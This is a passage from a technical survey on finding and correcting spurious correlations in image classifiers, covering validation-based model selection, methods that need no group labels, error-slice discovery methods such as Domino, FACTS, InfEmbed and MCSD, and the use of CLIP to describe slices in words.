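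They also found a problem with using average validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. During one period of training on Waterbirds, the network's accuracy on the exceptions kept rising while its accuracy on the ordinary images temporarily fell. Most images are ordinary, so the average fell too. A rule that keeps the model with the best average would pass over the models from this period, even though they were relying less on the background.

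### How few labels are enough

Labelling a validation set at least takes less work than labelling a training set. Liu and colleagues cut the validation sets to a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of their original size, and retuned Just Train Twice each time.

| Size of validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| 1/5 | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| 1/10 | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| 1/20 | 76.0% | 82.2% |

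A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is only 119 images, which someone could label in an afternoon. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that the standard validation set is balanced by group, unlike the training set. This makes the 119 images unusually informative. If the validation set's make-up matches the test set's, about 13 of them show waterbirds on land. A random sample of 119 images from the training distribution would contain one or two, and getting 13 would take over 1,100 images.

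At a twentieth of the full size, only six or seven waterbirds on land would remain, and worst-group accuracy fell by more than ten points. The corresponding CelebA set has 993 images, perhaps eight of them showing blond men, and accuracy didn't fall. With so few examples of the worst group, the outcome probably depends a lot on luck.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods for correcting a model that already relies on a spurious feature, using validation sets that were small and as biased as the training set. Most of these validation sets had 200 images, with only two from each minority group. For the four methods that used group labels, they chose settings by the average of the four groups' validation accuracies.

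A group with only two images can only have a measured accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right on 40% of a minority group has a 16% chance of getting both images right. If someone tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 97%. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but a long search is still likely to turn up a model that gets a perfect score by luck.

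Delzer and Bender found that validation accuracy can be a poor guide to choosing settings for P-ClArC, a method that estimates which direction in a network's internal representation corresponds to the spurious feature and removes it at one layer, which the user has to choose. In one version of the CelebA hair-color task, validation accuracy was highest for layer 1, but test accuracy was highest for layer 6. On a dataset of microscope images of ovarian follicles, where each minority group had more than two validation images, the model chosen by validation reached an average group accuracy of 76.6%. Changing only how the direction was computed would have raised this to 81.1%. Validation was a better guide on simple synthetic images, where two examples can represent a group fairly well.

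They didn't test Just Train Twice, but it would face the same difficulty, because the trouble lies in comparing the finished models.

A more basic problem is that validation labels, like training labels, require someone to suspect the feature already. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave open whether methods can do well with the wrong groups or with none.

### Methods with nothing to tune

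Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure what a method loses when nobody has group labels for choosing its settings. They call this the Price of Unawareness:

$$\text{PoU} = \frac{\max_{\gamma \in \Gamma} \mathrm{WGA}(\gamma)}{\mathrm{WGA}(\gamma_{\text{avg}})}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the set of settings tried, $\mathrm{WGA}(\gamma)$ is worst-group test accuracy with settings $\gamma$, and $\gamma_{\text{avg}}$ is the settings with the best average validation accuracy. A ratio of 1.36 means that the highest worst-group accuracy in $\Gamma$ was 1.36 times the worst-group accuracy with $\gamma_{\text{avg}}$.

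Targeted Augmentations for Bias mitigation (TAB) has no settings of its own to choose. It trains an ordinary model until it has fit the training data, recording the loss on every example after every pass. Within each class, TAB splits the examples into two clusters by their loss histories. It then repeats random examples from the smaller cluster until both are the same size, and trains a new model on the result. An exception that the model learned late should have a different loss history from an ordinary example, even if both end with a loss near zero, so nobody has to choose the pass at which to compare losses.

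The table compares the methods when average validation accuracy chooses the settings. "Mean" is the worst-group accuracy averaged over all the settings tried.

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen | Waterbirds, mean | Waterbirds, price | CelebA, chosen | CelebA, mean | CelebA, price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 44.9% | 27.2% | 1.03 | 34.8% | 24.5% | 1.01 |
| Learning from Failure | 51.1% | 51.7% | 1.32 | 40.0% | 45.6% | 1.68 |
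| Just Train Twice | 44.5% | 49.6% | 1.36 | 37.8% | 41.1% | 1.25 |
| TAB | 55.9% | 55.9% | 1.00 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 1.00 |

For Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure, the settings chosen by validation accuracy did worse on both datasets than randomly chosen settings would have done on average.

A low price doesn't mean that a method works well. Standard training has a price close to 1 because none of its settings worked well, and TAB's price is 1 by definition. The price also depends on which settings are searched. Just Train Twice's best result on Waterbirds in this experiment must have been about 60%, compared with the 86.7% that Liu and colleagues reported. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a smaller network and fixed the learning rate and weight penalty at values chosen for standard training. Their search therefore probably left out the strong weight penalties that Just Train Twice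 needs. They used the same two values for TAB, which may have worsened its results too.

TAB is the best of these methods on Waterbirds, but its smaller clusters contain only 41% of the exceptions, and 55.9% is still poor. Its more useful property may be that it does little harm when a dataset has no spurious correlation. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species with no known spurious feature, average accuracy was 74.8% with standard training, 73.0% with TAB and 69.9% with Just Train Twice.

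### Using inferred groups for validation

Another approach is to guess the groups in the validation set and use the guesses to choose settings. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, do this with a method called EVaLS. It starts from a model that has already had standard training, and changes only the last layer:

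1. Split the validation set at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, take the $k$ examples with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest loss from each class, and retrain the last layer on them.
3. In the second part, use EIIL to infer two environments, then divide each by class.
4. Repeat with different values of $k$ and other settings, and keep the model whose accuracy in its worst environment is highest.

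Another version uses the true groups in the last step, which shows how much the guessed groups reduce accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.4% | 47.4% | 18.7% |
| EVaLS, inferred environments | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
| EVaLS, true groups | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% |

Guessed groups work almost as well as true labels here. The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence than the CelebA one, because EVaLS retrains on validation images, and half the birds in the standard Waterbirds validation set are on the wrong background, unless Ghaznavi and colleagues changed it. CelebA's validation set doesn't have this artificial balance.

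Inferred environments can be better than true labels when those labels cover only some of the spurious features. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset with two spurious features and gave the methods labels for one. EVaLS with inferred environments did better on the full set of groups than the version that used the partial labels for selection. Both beat a method that used the partial labels for retraining as well as selection. Selecting with labels for a known feature favours models that ignore that feature, even if they rely on others.

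But EVaLS inherits EIIL's assumption that the original model relies on something spurious, and the validation scores would not show when that assumption is false.

The environments also have to differ enough. Ghaznavi and colleagues measured how much the share of minority examples differed between each class's two environments. The average difference was 28.7 percentage points on datasets with spurious correlations, but only 0.8 points for the rarer class of CivilComments and between 1 and 2 points for two of the classes in MultiNLI. They therefore treat CivilComments and MultiNLI as outside the method's scope. Measuring this difference requires group labels, so someone without them can't use it to check whether EVaLS suits their data.

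Wrongly guessed group labels can do more damage in validation than in training. In one of Delzer and Bender's experiments, the task was to recognize smiles, and the spurious feature was the opacity of a watermark. Only 20% of the images that an automatic procedure assigned to one minority group belonged there. With these labels, the method RR-ClArC reached an average group accuracy of 57.0%, compared with 68.7% with true labels. Yet training had produced a good model despite the errors. One of the method's 20 highest-ranked models would have done about as well as the model chosen with true labels, but it was not selected in validation.

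Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the most consistent method in Delzer and Bender's study, uses a teacher's judgments instead of group labels. It edits images until the model changes its answer, and the teacher says whether the correct answer has changed too. The validation score is the share of edits that did change the correct answer. A person could act as the teacher without suspecting any particular feature in advance, which makes the method attractive for unknown correlations. In the experiments, though, the teacher was a model that Delzer and Bender had trained on a group-balanced version of the data.

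### Checking a claim that a method needs no group labels

Published comparisons often use group labels to select the final model for every method. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, write that "all methods ultimately rely on group information for final model selection". They chose the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) by worst-group accuracy, even for methods they list as using no group labels in training or validation. This makes the comparison fair, but the scores don't show how those methods would do without group labels. Even with labels used for selection, Just Train Twice gets only 72.0% on Waterbirds in their results, a figure they take from an earlier benchmark.

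Group labels can enter at four points, and a paper's description of its training method usually covers only the first:

- **Training:** Check whether any model, including a helper or teacher, learned from data that someone had balanced by group. Retraining the last layer on a balanced validation set counts.
- **Validation:** Check which score chose the settings, and whether the validation set has the same group proportions as the training set. Default settings from an earlier paper can carry group information too, if its authors tuned them for worst-group accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoided reusing published settings for this reason.
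- **Checkpoint:** Check how the researchers decided when to stop, or which saved model to report. A method with no settings of its own can still benefit from labels here.
- **Benchmark:** Check how the researchers chose the datasets. If they used group labels to decide that a dataset suits the method, a good score there says little about data that nobody has examined.

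## Clustering errors into slices

The error set of Just Train Twice mixes landbirds on water, waterbirds on land, and ordinary waterbirds on water. Slice discovery methods try to separate such groups to help people understand the model. A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a characteristic, and an error slice is one where the model does worse than average.

### The slice discovery problem

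Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, give the standard statement of the problem. The input is a trained classifier and a labeled dataset, without group labels. The output is a set of slicing functions $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_{\hat{k}}$, each of which takes an example and its class label and returns 1 if the example belongs to that slice. If the data contain true slices $S_1, \dots, S_k$ on which the model does badly, the method succeeds when for every $S_u$ there is some $\psi_v$ with

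$$P\big(S_u = 1 \,\big|\, \psi_v(X, Y) = 1\big) > \beta .$$

In other words, more than a fraction $\beta$ of the examples in the discovered slice must belong to the true slice, but the discovered slice can still miss most of the true slice's members.

A useful slice must be coherent and have a high error rate. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. The set of all errors has an error rate of 100%, and a cluster of ducks on lakes is coherent, though the model may classify them correctly. Coherence is harder to define than error rate. Eyuboglu and colleagues call a slice coherent if it matches a concept that an expert in the field would recognize. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, instead require the model's errors within a slice to be "wrong for the same reason".

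Slice discovery methods usually examine a finished model on held-out examples. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, point out that a finished model's few training errors carry little information. For example, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, in *FACTS*, found that on a dataset with a 95% correlation, a standard model's training accuracy was only 0.1 percentage points lower on images that broke the correlation than on images that followed it.

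The held-out set must contain enough exceptions to form a cluster. The standard Waterbirds validation set does, because it is balanced by group. In a random sample of the same size from the training distribution, a standard model would misclassify only about four waterbirds on land.

### GEORGE and Spotlight

GEORGE (Sohoni and colleagues, 2020) compresses a model's internal features with UMAP, which tries to keep neighboring points together, and then clusters them within each class. It uses the clusters in place of group labels for group DRO, and picks the final model by its accuracy on the worst cluster. In results collected in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026), GEORGE reaches 76.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% for standard training.

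Clustering images by their features can group them by anything that varies between them, such as pose or lighting, even if it doesn't affect the model's accuracy. Appending each example's loss to its features before clustering is meant to fix this, but Eyuboglu and colleagues found that it often fails, probably because the loss is a single number among hundreds.

Spotlight, by d'Eon and colleagues (2021), starts from the loss instead. It places a round Gaussian "spotlight" among the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the inputs, with similar inputs close together) and adjusts it to maximize the average loss of the examples it covers. Without a minimum size, which Eyuboglu and colleagues set to 2% of the data, the spotlight could shrink to a handful of the worst examples. Repeating the search gives more slices. Spotlight can't distinguish landbirds classified as waterbirds from waterbirds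 classified as landbirds, because the two kinds of mistake can have exactly the same loss.

### Domino

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, looks at embeddings, labels and predictions together. For photographs, the embeddings come from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with accompanying text to give matching images and texts similar embeddings. (Because text shares the same space, Domino can also suggest a phrase for each slice.)

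Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats every held-out example as if it came from one of 25 slices. Each slice $S_j$ has a share of the data, a Gaussian cloud of embeddings, a distribution of true labels and a distribution of predicted labels. Fitting the model means maximizing

$$\ell(\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{25} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

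where $\phi$ stands for all the parameters of the slices, $z_i$ is the embedding of example $i$, $y_i$ its label and $\hat{y}_i$ the classifier's prediction. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how likely each example is to belong to each slice and refitting the slices to their likely members. Afterwards, Domino keeps the slices whose predictions differ most from their labels.

The weight $\gamma$ controls the trade-off between coherence and error. Suppose the classifier misclassifies a landbird as a waterbird. Slices A and B both contain landbirds, and the classifier gets 10% of slice A and 90% of slice B wrong. With $\gamma = 1$, the prediction makes slice B nine times as likely as slice A. With $\gamma = 10$, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the factor is $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion.

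The embedding can offset the prediction's effect, because Domino's embeddings have up to 128 dimensions after compression and the Gaussian multiplies together one factor for each. With 128 dimensions, the two cancel out if the image fits slice A just 19% better in every dimension. A large $\gamma$ therefore seems necessary for the errors to influence the slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering $\gamma$ when slices look incoherent and raising it when the model does well on them.

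Domino starts each slice with examples almost entirely from one cell of the confusion matrix, the table that counts examples by true and predicted label. It does this because, when the fitting started from clusters of embeddings, the slices mixed errors with correct answers.

### How often Domino finds a known slice

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model trained on it, and at least one known slice where the model's accuracy was at least 10 points lower than elsewhere. The data were photographs (984 settings), chest X-rays (221) and recordings of brain activity (30). In 706 settings, the slice came from a correlation between the label and another attribute. In the others, the slice was a rare subclass or had many wrong labels.

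Domino recovered 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The underlying measure is precision-at-10. It takes the ten test examples that most clearly belong to a discovered slice and counts how many are in the true slice. Each true slice is compared with whichever discovered slice matches it best:

$$\text{precision-at-10} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{u=1}^{k} \max_{v}\; \frac{\big|\,\text{top ten of } \psi_v \,\cap\, S_u\big|}{10}.$$

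Ten images are about as many as a person would look at, so this is a reasonable measure of what that person would see. It doesn't measure whether they would find the right slice among the others or draw the right conclusion from it.

On rare and mislabeled slices of photographs, Domino's mixture model had an average precision of 0.639, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best method. On correlation slices, however, Domino did worse than a much simpler baseline, which split the data into the cells of the confusion matrix.

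The group accuracies that Liu and colleagues report for Waterbirds show why clustering errors can work so well. On the balanced test set, their standard model would classify about 618 landbirds as waterbirds, and about 602 of these (97%) are on water. It would also classify about 200 waterbirds as landbirds, 88% of them on land. When a model relies on a single correlation, the type of error reveals the group even before clustering. A mixture model can still add correctly classified images to a slice if they look similar to the errors.

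The baseline depends heavily on how many exceptions there are. If the test set had the same group proportions as the training set, only about 67% of the landbirds in the first cell would be on water, and only about 28% of the waterbirds in the second would be on land. Garg and colleagues give a general formula. If a fraction $\rho$ of examples fit the correlation, and a two-class model's answer follows the spurious feature with probability $1-\epsilon$, then

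$$P(\text{exception} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)} .$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, 72% of errors are exceptions. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it is only 32%.

Exceptions were also common in Domino's benchmark. The correlation coefficients ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. If two attributes each occur in half the images, the share of exceptions falls from 40% to 10% over that range. The confusion matrix would probably do worse with rarer exceptions, and it can't separate two spurious features that cause the same type of error. Still, it takes almost no computation, and the main comparisons in the later papers discussed below don't include it.

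Averaged over all the trained photograph models, CLIP embeddings gave precision nearly 15 points higher than the classifier's own final-layer activations. On correlation slices the difference was much smaller, and on chest X-rays the activations were competitive with specialized embeddings. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a model has to represent any feature it relies on. A bird classifier that uses the background has activations that distinguish water from land, while one that fails on a rare subclass may never have learned to distinguish it from the rest of its class. Finding spurious correlations therefore depends less than finding rare subclasses on a good general-purpose embedding, which may not exist for unusual kinds of data.

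### Strengthening the correlation before slicing

FACTS, the method of Yenamandra and colleagues, uses the model's reliance on the spurious feature more deliberately. It first trains a new model with a strong penalty on large weights, so that it mainly learns the easy correlation. To choose the penalty without group labels, FACTS trains with several values and measures how much the probability given to the right answer varies within each class. A high variance suggests that the model is confidently right about images that fit the correlation and confidently wrong about exceptions.

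FACTS then fits a separate mixture model with 36 slices to each class. The mixture uses CLIP embeddings and the strengthened model's logits, which are the scores that model gives each class before converting them to probabilities. Domino uses only the predicted class, so it can't distinguish an exception that the model barely got right from an ordinary image.

FACTS and Domino both had a precision-at-10 of 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.9 on CelebA. The Waterbirds score is less impressive than it looks because half of each class in the test set is on the "wrong" background. If a method sorted each class into 36 groups at random, the best group would still average a precision of about 0.82. FACTS's precision stayed fairly stable when Yenamandra and colleagues looked at the top 642 images instead of the top ten. This is better evidence for FACTS, because random groups would score about 0.5 on the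 top 642.

NICO++ is a harder test, with photographs of six kinds of objects in six contexts, such as grass, water or dim light. Each class has five groups of exceptions. When 95% of the images in each context belonged to its matching class, FACTS scored 0.62 and Domino 0.27. With a 75% correlation, they scored 0.56 and 0.24. The table shows how FACTS does on the 95% version when its mixture model is given different information.

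| Information in the mixture model | Precision-at-10 |
|---|---|
| Predicted class only | 0.26 |
| CLIP embedding only | 0.38 |
| CLIP embedding and predicted class | 0.38 |
| Logits only | 0.58 |
| CLIP embedding and logits | 0.62 |

Most of the gain comes from the logits, and adding CLIP to them helps only slightly. This fits Eyuboglu and colleagues' finding that a model's own representation is a good guide to its correlations.

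Strengthening the correlation also helped when Yenamandra and colleagues simply ranked the training images by the probability the model gave to the right answer. The average precision for finding exceptions was 0.31 with the correlation strengthened, 0.14 with standard training, and 0.13 with the loss that Learning from Failure uses to bias its first network.

In the bird class, which was correlated with grass, the worst slices showed birds over water (21% accuracy) and at sunset (22%). The model correctly classified every bird in a slice with grass. Someone who saw these slices side by side would have a good chance of guessing the correlation. But FACTS assumes that each example has at most one spurious feature, and generated scenes would often have several.

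### Clustering by influence on training

Wang and colleagues take the idea of errors with the same cause literally. Their method, InfEmbed, groups test examples that depend on the training data in the same way. It uses influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test example $z$ would change if someone removed a training example $z'$ and retrained the model:

$$I(z', z) = \nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

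Here $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Each test example has one influence value per training example, which is too many to cluster, so InfEmbed compresses them into an embedding of about 100 numbers. The dot product of two examples' embeddings approximates the influence between them. InfEmbed then clusters the embeddings with K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster center.

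The calculation is simplest for a model's last layer. Ignoring the factor $H^{-1}$, two examples count as similar if

$$(y - p)^{\top}(y' - p')\; x^{\top}x'$$

is large, where $x$ is an example's last-layer representation, $y$ its label written as a vector, and $p$ the predicted probabilities. Take two landbirds that the model calls waterbirds with 90% confidence. The first product is 1.62. It falls to 0.09 if the model instead gets one of them right with 95% confidence, and it is −1.62 if one is a waterbird that the model calls a landbird with 90% confidence. Errors of the same type therefore group together when their representations are similar, without any weight like Domino's $\gamma$.

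InfEmbed had higher precision than Domino on the correlation slices of Domino's benchmark: 0.55 versus 0.45 on photographs, 0.62 versus 0.60 on chest X-rays, and 0.65 versus 0.55 on brain recordings.

InfEmbed can also list the training examples that did the most harm to a slice. Wang and colleagues added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray in one of five age groups, but not to the test X-rays. The worst slice InfEmbed found consisted of patients from that age group. About 80% of the most harmful training examples carried the added signal, so a person looking at them might well have noticed it. Wang and colleagues name as a major limitation that the held-out data must include the kind of error the user wants to find. Here it did, because the test X-rays from that age group lacked the signal that all the training ones had.

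Errors with the same cause don't always look alike. In ImageNet, a large photo dataset with 1,000 classes, one slice combined vine snakes with analog clocks. Few people would guess the connection from the slice alone, but the most harmful training images all contained a clock hand, which the model apparently mistakes for a thin snake.

The slices can also contain errors that don't come from spurious correlations. Among news articles, one slice had 45 business stories that the model classified as world news, perhaps because they named countries. Another had 139 articles, most of them labeled "science and technology" and classified as "business". Many were about technology companies, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these labels were wrong.

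### Searching directly for a compact slice

Yu and colleagues propose manifold compactness, a measure of coherence that doesn't require known slices. They connect each held-out example to its ten nearest neighbors in an embedding space such as CLIP's. A slice's compactness is the number of each example's neighbors that are also in the slice, averaged over the examples in the slice.

Their algorithm, MCSD, uses this measure directly in its search. It gives each of the $n$ examples a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and maximizes

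$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on example $i$, and $q_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is one of $i$'s nearest neighbors and 0 otherwise. The first term favors errors, the second favors compact slices, and $\alpha$ limits the slice's size. Because MCSD only needs losses, it also works for tasks other than classification. On images of traffic, for example, it found that a detector had trouble with pedestrians at night.

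The table gives precision-at-10 on the 886 publicly available settings from Domino's benchmark. Yu and colleagues counted only the worst slice in each setting, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Wang and colleagues. PlaneSpot, another clustering method, combines a two-dimensional map of the model's features with the model's confidence.

| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Slices with wrong labels |
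|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD is clearly the best of the four, but correlations are its hardest category, and fewer than half of its top ten examples belong to the true slice.

On the full CelebA dataset, it did better with the familiar correlation between blond hair and being a woman. The sampled images from its slice of blond people were all of men, and the classifier's accuracy on the slice was 33.8%, compared with 76.4% for blond people overall. The classifier had similar accuracy on Domino's slice, but the sampled images also included women, which would make the pattern harder to see. Based on the all-male sample, Yu and colleagues added held-out images of blond men to the training set, which raised worst-group accuracy from 37.8% to 59.8%. Adding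 the same number of random images raised it only to 42.4%.

### Clustering in a space of named concepts

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) clusters errors using human-named concepts instead of general-purpose embeddings. The method requires a concept bottleneck model, which predicts whether concepts such as "medium size" or "lake" are present in an image, then predicts the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE takes the model's errors on held-out data and finds the concepts that would most change the model's answers if altered. It then clusters the errors by the model's scores for these concepts, so the slices come with concept names.

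The next table compares methods on the version of the model that learned concepts and classes together. MetaShift contains photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. The CelebA task here is to predict sex, and the known slices are blond men and women with heavy makeup. "Purity" is the share of all examples in the matching slice, not just the top ten, that belong to the true slice.

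| Method | Waterbirds, precision-at-10 | Waterbirds, purity | CelebA, precision-at-10 | CelebA, purity | MetaShift, precision-at-10 | MetaShift, purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| GEORGE | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Domino | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

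Domino's 0.62 on Waterbirds is far below the 1.0 that Yenamandra and colleagues reported. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where exceptions are rare, not from the balanced standard set. They also allowed Domino at most 20 slices, which leaves fewer chances for a lucky match. Konforti and colleagues' set-up is closer to that of someone who doesn't know their dataset is biased.

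The purity comparison unfairly favors CB-SLICE because it clusters only errors, while the other methods' slices can include images that the model classified correctly. A bigger problem is that CB-SLICE needs concept labels for its training images. For Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues used 112 labels for parts of the birds and added the background as a concept. The spurious feature was therefore already among the concepts, and CB-SLICE only had to pick it out. For MetaShift, an automatic pipeline supplied other concepts, but the researchers again added the spurious attributes themselves.

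A list of concepts can still reveal combinations that nobody had considered. In one Waterbirds slice, the model misclassified landbirds as waterbirds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized. About 94% of the birds labeled "medium size" are waterbirds, as are close to 100% of those with a lake in the background. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone didn't explain these errors.

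### Building the groups into the model

Garg and colleagues published a method in June 2026 that builds the split between errors and correct answers into the classifier. After one to three passes through the training data, the model sends the examples it got right to an "easy" branch for their class and the ones it got wrong to a "hard" branch. It then trains further to predict both the class and the branch, and it can split the branches again. The resulting tree assigns each new image to a class and a probable group.

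After one split on Waterbirds, the hard landbird branch contained 82.2% of the landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird branch contained 74.4% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the hard blond branch contained 73.3% of the blond men.

These figures measure how many of the exceptions a branch catches, but a branch can catch most of them and still consist mainly of other examples. The easy blond branch kept only 74.2% of the blond women, so up to 25.8% may have gone to the hard branch. In the proportions of the CelebA training set, that would be up to 5,900 women alongside about 1,000 men. Someone looking through such a branch might not notice that men were over-represented.

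The tree reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, well above GEORGE, without using group labels to choose its settings. The standard Waterbirds validation set is balanced, which probably helped. Like Just Train Twice, the tree relies on the spurious feature being the easier one to learn. Garg and colleagues also warn that in very imbalanced data, a small share of misplaced examples from a large group can outnumber the exceptions in a hard branch.

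### What the user has to choose

CLIP is a common choice of embedding for photographs, but it isn't essential. Eyuboglu and colleagues found no difference on trained models between CLIP and an embedding learned from images alone. Yu and colleagues replaced CLIP with an ordinary image classifier in MCSD and still found compact slices with low accuracy on CelebA. Other kinds of data may require a new embedding. For chest X-rays, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained one on 89,651 images paired with radiologists' reports. When the target is a spurious correlation, starting with the model's own activations or logits takes less work.

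The number of slices is harder to choose. Too few can merge different causes of error, while too many leave a person with a lot to look through. FACTS produces 36 slices for each of the six classes in NICO++, which makes 216 slices, or 2,160 images at ten per slice. Sorting the slices by accuracy puts most of the exceptions near the top, so a person can stop early. Konforti and colleagues suggest adding slices until CB-SLICE's loss stops improving, which worked on the one dataset they tested it on, a set of handwritten digits. One version of InfEmbed works without a preset number of slices. The user asks for, say, slices with at least 25 examples and at most 40% accuracy, and the method keeps splitting clusters until it finds some or the clusters become too small.

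MCSD looks for one slice at a time, so its user sets the slice's size instead. On blond people in CelebA, a slice of 1% of the data had 19.2% accuracy but a compactness of only 3.31. At 5%, accuracy was 33.8% and compactness was 8.09. At 30%, accuracy was 67.7%, not far below the model's overall accuracy.

We can't use precision-at-10 to tune the weight on error relative to coherence on new data, because that requires knowing the true slices. Yu and colleagues instead split the validation set in half, search one half with several values of $\lambda$, and apply the resulting slices to the other half. For image classifiers, they keep the most compact slice whose accuracy is at least 15 points below overall. If a model fails on several unrelated kinds of image, many slices may pass this test, and the most compact one need not be the one with the spurious correlation.

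## Describing a slice in words

Even with a good slice, someone still has to look through the pictures and guess what they have in common. A phrase like "in a bamboo forest" is quicker to read than ten photographs, and a person can use it to search for more examples. But the phrase comes from another model, which can describe the pictures incorrectly. Domino forms its slices first and then describes them in words. Newer methods use language earlier, in some cases before examining any errors.

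### Images and text in one space

CLIP, which supplies Domino's embeddings for photographs, has one network for images and one for text. Training moves each image's embedding toward that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a version for chest X-rays in batches of 64, so each X-ray's embedding was moved toward that of its matching report and away from those of 63 others.

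After CLIP is trained, the dot product of an image's embedding and a phrase's embedding measures how well the two match. To describe an image, we can embed a list of candidate phrases and pick the one with the highest dot product. Someone has to supply the list, because CLIP doesn't generate phrases.

Domino does this for a whole slice at a time, and picks the phrase

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{t}\; g(t)^{\top}\big(\bar{z}_{\text{slice}} - \bar{z}_{\text{class}}\big).$$

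Here $g(t)$ is the embedding of phrase $t$, $\bar{z}_{\text{slice}}$ is the average embedding of the slice's images (weighted by how clearly each image belongs to the slice), and $\bar{z}_{\text{class}}$ is the average embedding for the most common class in the slice.

Without subtracting the class average, most slices of waterbirds would get the description "waterbird". Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, one for waterbirds and one for forests, and the slice average were (0.8, 0.5) and the class average (0.8, 0.1). The phrase "waterbird", at (1, 0), scores 0.8 against the slice average, and "forest", at (0, 1), scores 0.5. Subtracting the class average from the slice average leaves (0, 0.4), against which "forest" scores 0.4 and "waterbird" scores 0.

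For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues made their list of candidate descriptions by putting "a photo of" in front of each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. For CelebA, they had a language model fill the gaps in thirty templates and kept the 10,000 most likely results. For X-rays, they used 159,830 passages from doctors' reports.

Domino ranked the true name of the slice, or a synonym, first for 41.0% of the correlation slices in photographs and in the top ten for 55.4%. That is far better than chance with thousands of candidates, but for nearly half of the slices, someone reading the top ten phrases wouldn't see the right one and couldn't tell it was missing. The test was also fairly easy, because Eyuboglu and colleagues built the slices from existing labels in CelebA and ImageNet, so each one already had a short name.

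Methods that describe slices after finding them sometimes produce descriptions that make no sense. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) quotes "a photo of setup by banana" and "a photo of skiing at sandal". One likely cause is that the slice mixes several things, so its average embedding lies between them and close to an irrelevant phrase. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that such mixing happens easily. It measured distances in CLIP's space between CelebA photographs, which are labelled for 40 attributes. Two photographs that shared at least five attributes were farther apart than a random pair 34% of the time.

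### Keywords from captions of the mistakes

Bias-to-Text, the method of Kim, Mo and colleagues, in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, needs neither clusters nor a list of phrases. It has a captioning model write a sentence about each misclassified image in a class, and an ordinary keyword extractor pulls out the common terms. It then scores each keyword $a$ by

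$$s(a) = \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}}),$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the average CLIP similarity between the keyword and the images of that class that the classifier got wrong or right.

A standard model misclassifies some waterbirds as landbirds. Most of these birds are on land, and their captions include sentences like "a bird in the forest". The keywords are "bamboo", "forest" and "woods", but also "bird" and "species". "Bird" fits the correctly classified images just as well, so its score is −0.17, while "bamboo" scores 2.85 and "forest" 2.27. (The scores are evidently multiplied by 100, since a difference between two cosine similarities can't exceed 2.) Among the keywords for this class, higher scores went with lower accuracy on matching images (correlation −0.95).

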